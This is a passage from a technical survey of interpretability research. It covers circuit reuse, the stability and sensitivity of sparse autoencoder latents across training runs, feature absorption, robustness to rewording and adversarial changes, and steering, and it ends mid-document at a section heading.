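The table gives results for two attribution methods. EAP-IG is a form of attribution patching that averages gradients along a path between two inputs, and RelP is the one-pass method that Arora and colleagues used.

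| Units and attribution method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (points of accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |

Attention heads and blocks recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit hurts performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. Few neurons recur, but removing those few hurts performance a great deal, mainly on their own task. Replacing units with their averages instead of zero led to the same conclusions.

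Reuse is high partly because the units are large. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the top 10% of its attention heads and MLP blocks contains 24 units. Under EAP-IG, nearly all of these are MLP blocks. If all 24 were blocks, any two circuits would share at least 22 of them, so reuse would be high whatever the task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to all six task circuits. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which has little to do with addition or science questions in particular.

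The units identified as used for a task also depend a lot on the attribution method. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of units they share divided by the number in either circuit. Two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks had a higher overlap, 0.56.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with SAE latents from every layer, and the latents behaved much like neurons. Mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model and at least 91% on every task for heads and blocks. Most of the difference between latents and neurons came from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap, measured here as a share of the model's original accuracy, was 28.3% for latents and 29.7% for neurons. Circuits made of latents were smaller, averaging 226 units compared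 with 2,242 for neurons. A dictionary four times as wide did not raise reuse on the three tasks they checked.

Indirect object identification is the most informative case. Removing the 256 latents that recurred across its examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top 10% of latents made the correct name at least 100,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from example to example. A latent for "Anna", for instance, can be essential when the answer is Anna but inactive when it is Paul. The comparison is somewhat unfair because each example's own set was larger, with more than 1,000 latents. Still, it clearly shows that latents can recur without being needed, and it suggests that the network can depend on latents that don't recur.

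### Different circuits for the same computation

Reuse can be low even if the network computes the answer the same way each time. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), a study of variance in circuit discovery, reports that a component's importance differed from input to input even when calculated exactly. Averaging over a limited sample and then applying a cutoff can turn small differences into different circuits. For example, two components with nearly equal scores on either side of the cutoff may swap places when the sample changes.

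Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate this kind of noise from real differences between inputs. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path. Their replacement multiplies the change in each step by the gradient in that step, then adds the results. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for three steps and rises to 4 in the fourth, and the gradient is 0 for the first three steps and 2 in the fourth. The average gradient is 0.5, so EAP-IG gives $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, while the replacement gives $4 \times 2 = 8$, the true effect. They drew four batches of 1,000 examples from the same dataset and found a circuit for each. The circuits from different batches overlapped at least as much with the new method as with EAP-IG, and often more, so some of the earlier variation came from the scoring.

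Rewording the task had a larger effect. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues conclude that different templates activate different circuits, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can be phrased in countless ways.

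But two circuits can have few connections in common and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", later sees "A B C", and must continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models, giving 75 circuits. The search goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one that has little effect when patched.

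The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and the rare-token circuits were larger. However, connections found for only one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal states between bands also worked. Repeated searches within a single band produced different circuits too, which suggests that the search selects somewhat arbitrarily among interchangeable connections.

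These tests can detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and answer from memory under another, then used the same analysis and found two distinct mechanisms. On the main task, the analysis could have missed an advantage of one or two percentage points. It also treated heads and MLP blocks as whole units, so different bands might still use different features inside the same block.

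### Matching latents between runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE has no particular connection to latent 12 in another. Researchers match them by cosine similarity, which compares the directions $d_i$ and $d'_j$ of two latents:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d'_j\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two features' directions is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. A match by chance is very unlikely at this threshold in GPT-2's 768-dimensional residual stream, where even the closest of 16,384 random directions would seldom have a cosine above 0.17 with a given direction.

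The simplest rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In practice the two rules mostly agree.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

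Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. So the 42% is an average over latents that nearly always reappear and latents that almost never do.

The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine runs and the rarest in only one, but many unmatched latents fired more often than widely shared ones. Some unmatched latents also had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1. SAEs overlapped less when they had larger dictionaries or allowed more latents to fire per token. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition"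 of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

More training data makes latents more reproducible, even after other measures of quality have levelled off. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million.

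The share was already 66.6% with 5 million tokens when the encoder and decoder pairings only had to agree on a partner. But this criterion can match unrelated latents, such as one for medical words and one for mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so some of the agreement may come from the same starting weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs, because all of its SAEs started from the same seed.

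### Stable and unstable latents in GPT-2

The largest study of stability is by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 fire per token. All 96 saw the same tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights. The stability of latent $i$ is the probability that a new run contains a match for it:

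$$p_i = \Pr\Big(\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d^{\text{new}}_j\big) \ge 0.7\Big)$$

For each latent, Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match. They called a latent stable if the share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. Roughly half of the latents were stable and 8–10% were unstable.

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Other SAEs with a match, out of 95 | 91 or more | 4 or fewer |
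| Average firing frequency | 0.44% of tokens | 0.18% of tokens |
| Explanations that contain "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |
| Explanations that contain "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |

A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "wr", while a typical stable one responds to the phrase "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The difference is large enough that GPT-5, given only a language model's explanations of the latents, sorted stable from unstable ones with 88% accuracy.

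Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, so removing equal numbers of each would make the unstable ones look less important than they are. Gerasimov and colleagues therefore removed four randomly chosen unstable latents for every stable one. Based on average firing frequencies, this removes about 1.6 times as many firings from the unstable group, which helps make up for their weaker firing. The researchers put the SAE's reconstruction, without the chosen latents, back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token.

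Even so, removing the stable latents did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. This suggests that GPT-2 relies more on stable latents when processing ordinary text, at least on average. It doesn't show that every stable latent matters or that every unstable one is dispensable, because the test removed random groups of latents.

Stability also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The next table compares several designs on the same layer of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in GPT-2's activations that the SAE reproduces.

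| SAE design | Latents firing per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations less well than the others. JumpReLU matches the reconstruction of the denser TopK SAE with about a third as many unstable latents. Stability also depends on the layer and the dictionary size. With TopK SAEs, the share of unstable latents ranged from 0.5% in one layer of Gemma 2 2B to 46.8% in a layer of Pythia 160M with a dictionary of 65,536 latents. A latent's stability therefore depends on the particular training recipe as well as the latent itself.

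### Different axes for the same plane

A latent may be unstable because SAEs can describe the same real structure equally well in many ways. Suppose part of a network's activations varies freely within a plane. An SAE can reach any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of three directions 120 degrees apart. One SAE might learn directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in one SAE is then 60 degrees from the nearest direction in the other, a cosine of 0.5. No latent in one SAE has a close match in the other, although both SAEs describe the plane perfectly.

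The number of active latents also depends on the run. The second SAE represents a signal of length 1 at 60 degrees with one latent, while the first needs two, at 0 and 120 degrees, each with an activation of 1. Removing only the latent at 0 degrees would change the signal without eliminating it.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. They measured how many dimensions each group of latents spreads over, using the effective rank. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of latent directions, and $q_k$ is each one's share of their total, then

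$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\Big).$$

A matrix with two singular values has an effective rank of 2 if they are equal and near 1 if one is much larger than the other. With equal numbers of latents from each group, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable latents and 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions.

They then took the main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE and measured how well they accounted for the unstable latents in another. These directions did nearly as well as the second SAE's own main directions. A classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions also worked about equally well on a different SAE. Unstable latents therefore occupy much the same region in each run, even though the individual latents change.

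This region is a large part of the activation space. A random set of 400 directions in 768 dimensions would already capture about half of the variance of any latents. The evidence is how closely the results within one run agree with those across runs.

A test on artificial data shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues built 32-dimensional data from 100 known features, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. That rate is well above the 5% cutoff for unstable latents in GPT-2, so the test reproduces the effect only weakly. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

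If the ambiguity is real, more data alone may not remove it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs will converge on the same latents as their data grow, provided the best possible dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. If several dictionaries are equally good, the guarantee no longer holds. In the GPT-2 experiments, the unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

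### From recurring to relied on

Stable latents are arguably the ones a network relies on. A latent that returns in nearly every run can't be an accident of one random start, so it reflects something in the activations. Training shaped those activations to help the network predict, so later layers probably read whatever is prominent in them. Removing the latent should therefore make the predictions worse, and removing groups of stable latents did make them worse in the masking test.

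One weakness is that a latent might recur because the method favours it, since all the runs share the same text, design and training objective. In the replication that Bricken and colleagues published, an uninterpretable cluster of very rare latents also recurred across seeds.

The SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activations, not to predict the output, so a feature that accounts for a lot of variance will tend to recur whether or not later layers use it. An SAE could easily miss or unstably represent a feature that explains little of the variance but that the network's output depends on, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' small network.

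The reverse argument, that a network doesn't rely on unstable latents, is even weaker. In the example of the plane, no latent is stable, yet the network could depend on the plane completely. The right test is to remove the whole region. Removing many unstable latents at once comes closer to this than removing them one by one, and it had only a modest effect on GPT-2's predictions. So the region probably contributes something on ordinary text, but less than the stable latents do.

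Another result suggests that unstable latents are more than noise. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and was more stable. But the training also moved some of its latents toward less reproducible directions, presumably because these improved reconstruction.

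### SAEs trained on random networks

An unstable latent may not be real even if it has a clear meaning, like the one for country names in court citations. The best reason for caution comes from experiments on randomised networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They randomised every weight in some copies but kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) in others.

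A language model described each latent from examples, and each description was scored by how well it predicted where the latent fires. In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

A possible explanation is that a random network still turns the same token into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a latent for that token, and such a latent is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks did tend to fire on only one or a few tokens. The variety of tokens that latents fired on grew with depth in the trained networks but not in the random ones. They suggest that either text has a sparse structure that a random network preserves or the random layers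 make the activations sparser, but they leave open which is right.

Another control keeps the trained network but randomises part of the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the latents' directions or their activation patterns at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. So a clear description, or even a successful edit, doesn't show that an SAE has found the network's own features.

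Stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable and most were unstable, although many still had good descriptions. This weakens the objection that stable latents come only from the text and the SAE's design, since both were the same for the two networks. Much of the difference must come from what the trained network had learned.

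### Training SAEs to be more stable

If stability is desirable, one option is to train for it directly. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on the size of the SAE's own weights:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2\big)$$

Each decoder direction had a fixed length of 1, so in practice the penalty acted only on the encoder. The TopK SAEs were trained on Pythia-70M from three random starts, and a latent counted as alive if its encoder and decoder directions were at least slightly aligned. With the penalty, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from under 2% to about 35%.

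The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. In the setting that Jedryszek and Crook used for steering, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. Deleting unstable latents would alone raise the percentage that are shared, but the number of shared latents seems to have risen too, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more, so much of the gain may come from having fewer latents. Jedryszek and Crook suspect the same, but they did not train a small SAE without the penalty to check.

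The steering test used 300 randomly chosen living latents from each SAE. A language model judged whether steering had moved the text toward the concept in the latent's description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it.

The second figure leaves out 115 of the 300 latents because the automatic pipeline could not produce a valid description for them. Without the penalty, all 300 had one. If the 115 count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0%, and chance could easily explain the difference from 6.3%. Each describable latent in the more stable SAE offers a better chance of success, but the penalty leaves far fewer latents to steer with. If the sampled rates hold for the whole dictionary, trying every latent once should produce about 140 successes with the penalty, compared with about 1,000 without it.

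## Whether a feature fires on every input of its kind

A latent can be stable across training runs and still fail to fire on many inputs that have the property it seems to represent. A latent is robust if it fires whenever its property is present, even when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a new wording or an extra comma.

Robustness is also different from precision. Let $z(x) = 1$ when the property is present in input $x$. Then

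$$\text{precision} = \Pr(z = 1 \mid f > 0), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \Pr(f > 0 \mid z = 1).$$

Suppose a latent for French fires on 60 of 100 French sentences and on one of 100 English ones. Its precision is 98%, but its sensitivity is only 60%. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires, so they don't see the ones it misses. The Arabic latent's failure to fire on "al-" is one such miss.

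Low sensitivity can make a network seem to rely on a property less than it does. Suppose a property is present on 1% of tokens and contributes 0.2 to the output measure each time, so its average contribution over all tokens is 0.002. If the latent for that property fires on only 60% of those tokens, the contribution measured by removing the latent is only 0.0012 on average. The rest goes through other latents or the SAE's error term.

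### New texts of the same kind

To measure sensitivity, researchers need inputs that have the property, chosen without checking whether the latent fires on them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write these inputs. For each latent, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 short passages on which it fired. They showed these to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write new passages with the traits they had in common. If a latent fired on mentions of watermelon, for example, GPT-4.1-mini wrote sentences about watermelons. The latent's sensitivity is the share of ten new passages on which it fires.

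They did not give the model a description of the latent, although that is more common. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description made the new passages less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too broad.

The main test used an SAE with about a million latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity, but some with a clear meaning did not. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. These scores are rough estimates because each is based on only ten passages. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 has about a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, so some of the 82 may be more sensitive than their scores suggest. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest scores.

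Another possible explanation is that the new passages did not resemble the old ones. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare them without knowing where each passage came from. The judges rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83% of real examples. Only one of the 62 passages that had failed seemed unrelated.

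Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 for those with 65,000. The decline remained after adjusting for how often latents fire. Smaller SAEs, covering seven designs, showed the same trend.

Sensitivity had almost no correlation with frequency (−0.06), but the study excluded the rarest latents. It needed 15 passages per latent from 2 million tokens, so a latent had to fire on at least about 1 token in 130,000 to be included. A similar cutoff would have removed many of the interpretable latents that Bricken and colleagues found. The study also dropped latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed many that depend on a long context. Together, the two filters excluded 79% of the latents in the widest SAEs. The test is therefore least informative about rare latents, which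 are the hardest to tell apart from unused ones.

### Latents close to the cutoff

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested TopK SAEs on paraphrases. They averaged the activations over each text and checked which latents were active both before and after rewording. The results differed between rarer and more common latents.

In a TopK SAE, a latent can miss an input of its kind because only the $k$ latents with the highest scores fire. Suppose $k$ is 2 and three latents have scores of 5, 2.1 and 2.0. If a paraphrase changes the scores to 5, 2.0 and 2.1, the third latent fires instead of the second, although neither score has changed much. Huang and colleagues varied $k$ in SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2. They called a cutoff crowded if the lowest score kept and the highest score dropped differed by less than 0.01.

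| Places ($k$) | Sensitivity of rarer latents | Texts with a crowded cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

These figures are averages over three dictionary widths, and width made little difference. In the SAEs for which Huang and colleagues report sensitivity, it stayed above 0.95 for latents active on at least half of the texts. Distance from the cutoff also predicted which latents would stop firing after a paraphrase. In the closest group, 94.1% stopped, compared with 0.6% in the farthest group.

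Tian and colleagues found the opposite, that SAEs with more active latents were more sensitive on average. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because one covers all latents that passed the filters and the other only a rarer group. Which latents count as rare can also change with $k$, because the average latent fires more often when more latents are allowed to fire.

"Rare" here means active on 0.5% to 5% of the averaged activations. Many interpretable latents fire on far less than 0.5% of individual tokens. Neither study tested latents that fire once in a million tokens.

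Some of the dropouts come from the SAE and not from GPT-2. Huang and colleagues left GPT-2 unchanged and added a penalty to the SAE's training that keeps a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors when the text is reworded. On texts they had not used to design the penalty, the sensitivity of the rarer latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost the same reconstruction error. But the penalty did not help on Gemma-2-9B, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B sensitivity was already 0.929 without it.

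A latent's failure to fire on a paraphrase isn't always an error either. Paraphrases preserve the general meaning of a text, but a latent may represent its spelling or grammar. For example, a latent for words that start with "wr" should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces "wrote" with "penned".

### When a specific latent replaces a general one

Sometimes a latent systematically misses some inputs of its kind. A latent for mathematics may fire on geometry and calculus but not on algebra, because a separate algebra latent fires there instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and trace it to the sparsity penalty.

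Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $p$ stands for mathematics and $c$ for what is particular to algebra. A text about geometry has the activation vector $p$, and one about algebra has $p + c$. With one latent for each direction, the algebra text needs two latent activations of 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. But the SAE can learn a latent in the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$. This latent alone reconstructs the algebra text with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about $1.41\lambda$. The mathematics latent can then stay at zero on algebra with no loss of accuracy.

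A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have a mathematics latent that doesn't fire on algebra, because algebra never occurs without mathematics. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on four artificial features, and it recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

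They found the same pattern in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent fired on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with a probe for initial S as the first latent's, but its activation was about five times as high, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

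Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S when it had to name the word's first letter. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, removing what remained had no significant effect. So the model still used the general property on "short", although the general latent did not fire. A researcher who ablated only the general latent would have found no effect on this word and could have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the word's first letter.

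Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The true rate is probably higher than the measured rate, which includes only cases in which one absorbing latent had a much larger effect than any other.

A strong penalty can also favour keeping the general latent and dropping the specific ones. Suppose $k$ specific concepts are active together, each of which differs from the general concept by an amount $\alpha$. If the penalty is $\lambda$ for each active latent, coding them separately costs $k\lambda$. A single general latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

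$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

In *HiPACE*, Zhang (2026) derives this boundary and tests its consequences on families of words, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". In SAEs for Pythia-160M, the gaps between general and specific directions followed the predicted order, even for families not used to choose the test.

Latents also miss inputs for reasons other than absorption, and the absorbing latent often isn't a subtype of the general one. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 SAEs and found that about half of the tokens they fired on did not start with the general latent's letter. For example, a latent for "st" fired in place of the "s" latent on "stasis", but it also fired on "isStatic".

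Overall, absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that a letter's latent missed, though the share was 50–71% in some of the TopK SAEs. Other misses seem to come from the model itself. On certain Indonesian verbs, the model encoded the first letter only weakly, and absorption accounted for almost none of the misses.

Zhang and colleagues also question whether "starts with B" is the right label. The latent that best covered words starting with B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so "has a B near the start" describes it better. Sensitivity depends on the property that researchers test for, so a poor label can make a latent look less reliable than it is.

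### Small changes to ordinary prompts

The largest study of how small input changes affect active latents is Mei and Ma (2026), *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, which covers 27 SAEs on eight language models. They altered each of 1,000 prompts in several ways and compared the latents active at the same word before and after.

| Change to the prompt | Active latents that went silent |
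|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence before it | 47% |
| A distracting note before it | 49% |
| An instruction to restate and answer it | 45% |
| A label such as "Prompt:" | 48% |
| Extra punctuation | 19% |
| Another word swapped | 13% |

In the Pythia models, most of these latents' apparent fragility came from changes in the model's activations, not from an unreliable SAE. Through attention, a new sentence can change what a later word's activations represent. Blocking attention to the irrelevant sentence reduced the latents' response to about 5.5% of its original size.

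Some latents should stop firing after such a change. For example, a latent for position in the text no longer has the same input when another sentence comes first. Mei and Ma did not check whether each latent's own property was still present, so their figures measure changes in firing, whether or not those changes were errors.

The changes were also fairly regular. Mei and Ma selected latents that repeatedly rose or fell under one kind of alteration. These latents moved in the same direction on 95% of new variants, compared with 76% for random latents from the same pool. In a separate test, they trained a linear classifier on the latents to detect harmful prompts. In Gemma 3 4B, the selected latents changed the classifier's score about eleven times as much as other latents with similar weights in the classifier. This matters for monitors built from latents, but it does not show that the language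 model uses the latents in the same way.

Adding an adjective is a stricter test, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared latents on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". If $F_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun alone and $F_k$ the set after adding $k$ adjectives, the share lost is

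$$R_k = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}.$$

This share was typically between 20% and 60%, and it grew with more adjectives. In artificial data, by contrast, SAEs that were wide enough mostly kept the latents for one feature when another was added.

Absorption could explain some of the loss if, for instance, a latent for yellow objects replaced a general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed similar trends. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been detectable at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. Bolik and colleagues suggest that the model may have used these latents before they disappeared. They did not remove the latents at the earlier layer, so this possibility is untested.

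Paraphrases and synonyms keep more of the same latents active. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3-27B, the latents active for a sentence and for its paraphrase have an average overlap of 0.63, measured as the number active for both divided by the number active for either. If both versions activate equally many latents, about 77% of each version's latents are also active for the other.

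The latents that keep firing are probably the stronger ones. When Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap between the most active latents fell by about 30%, but none of the highly active latents they tracked individually stopped firing. This fits the result on TopK SAEs, where latents far from the cutoff rarely dropped out. In separate tests, Li and colleagues chose words to do as much damage as possible and could switch off most of the latents they targeted, although probes could still detect general properties such as harmfulness from the model's activations.

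Weakly active latents drop out most easily, so counting the latents that change may overstate how much the network's computation changes. A better test is whether a latent's causal effect persists. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measured this on indirect object identification, replacing the places and objects in the sentences with ones absent from the SAE's training data. Removing a latent for a name lowered the model's preference for the correct answer by 0.79 logits on average, compared with 0.89 on the original sentences. The model's overall preference also fell slightly, from 3.73 to 3.47, so the latents' relative contribution hardly changed. The effects were larger for some names and smaller for others.

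### Predictive features that tiny changes can flip

Adversarial examples pose the hardest challenge to the idea that a network routinely uses only robust features. They are inputs that have been changed, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers are vulnerable partly because they use features that predict the correct label but that tiny changes can flip.

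Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, sets out their definitions in a published reply. A feature here is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, its usefulness is its correlation with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$. Its robust usefulness is what remains when an adversary adds the worst possible change $\delta$ of at most size $\epsilon$:

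$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} y f(x + \delta)\Big]$$

For a linear feature, robust usefulness equals usefulness minus the most the adversary can move the feature. If the usefulness is 0.4 and the adversary can move the feature by 0.6, the robust usefulness is −0.2. The feature helps classify ordinary images, but under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

To test whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that the fragile features pointed to a different class, then labelled the images as that class. An image that people would still call a frog could have the label "truck". A new classifier trained on these images still generalised to ordinary images with their true labels. It could not have learned this from robust features such as the frog's shape, because those pointed to the wrong label during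 training. The fragile features must have carried enough information to classify ordinary images.

Goh objects that the definition also covers features whose fragile part is useless. Let $A$ be a robust feature with usefulness 0.5, and let $B$ be an unrelated feature with usefulness 0 that an adversary can move by 1. Their mixture $0.8A + 0.6B$ has usefulness 0.4, and the adversary can move it by 0.6, the same figures as before. So the mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive value comes from $A$.

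In an answer published with Goh's reply, Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows such mixtures, but point out that these cannot explain the experiment. The small alteration would flip only $B$, so $A$ would still point to the original class while the image was labeled as another. A classifier trained on those images would learn to associate $A$ with the wrong class and fail on ordinary images. Goh also accepts that the experiment separates the two cases, but considers it an open problem to find a concise definition that does so. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe a more precise definition as important future work.

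The experiment is good evidence that image classifiers can use fragile features on ordinary inputs. Fragility alone is therefore not a reason to dismiss a latent in a language model, though the experiment doesn't show that any particular fragile latent matters. If a latent stops firing when one word changes, researchers can test whether it matters by removing it on the original wording, where it was active.

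## How readily a feature changes what the network does

Even a feature that fires on every input of its kind may have little influence on the output. Steering is a popular way to check a feature's influence because the effects appear in the text the model writes. The experimenter raises the feature's activation by a specified amount, lets the model continue writing, and records how much its behaviour changed and whether the text is still coherent.

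Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, define a latent's steerability as the smallest push that changes behaviour by a set amount:

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge \theta\}$$

Khan and colleagues define $B$ as the share of prompts that the model refuses to answer, and set $\theta$ to 10 percentage points. If a model refuses 40% of prompts without steering, 46% with a push of 2 and 53% with a push of 3, $\alpha^*$ is 3. They tried eight pushes between 0.25 and 20 on 100 prompts, and discarded outputs that were extremely short, repetitive or improbable. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 88 of 100 latents reached the threshold, nearly all of them at a push of 2, 3 or 5.

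### Small and large pushes

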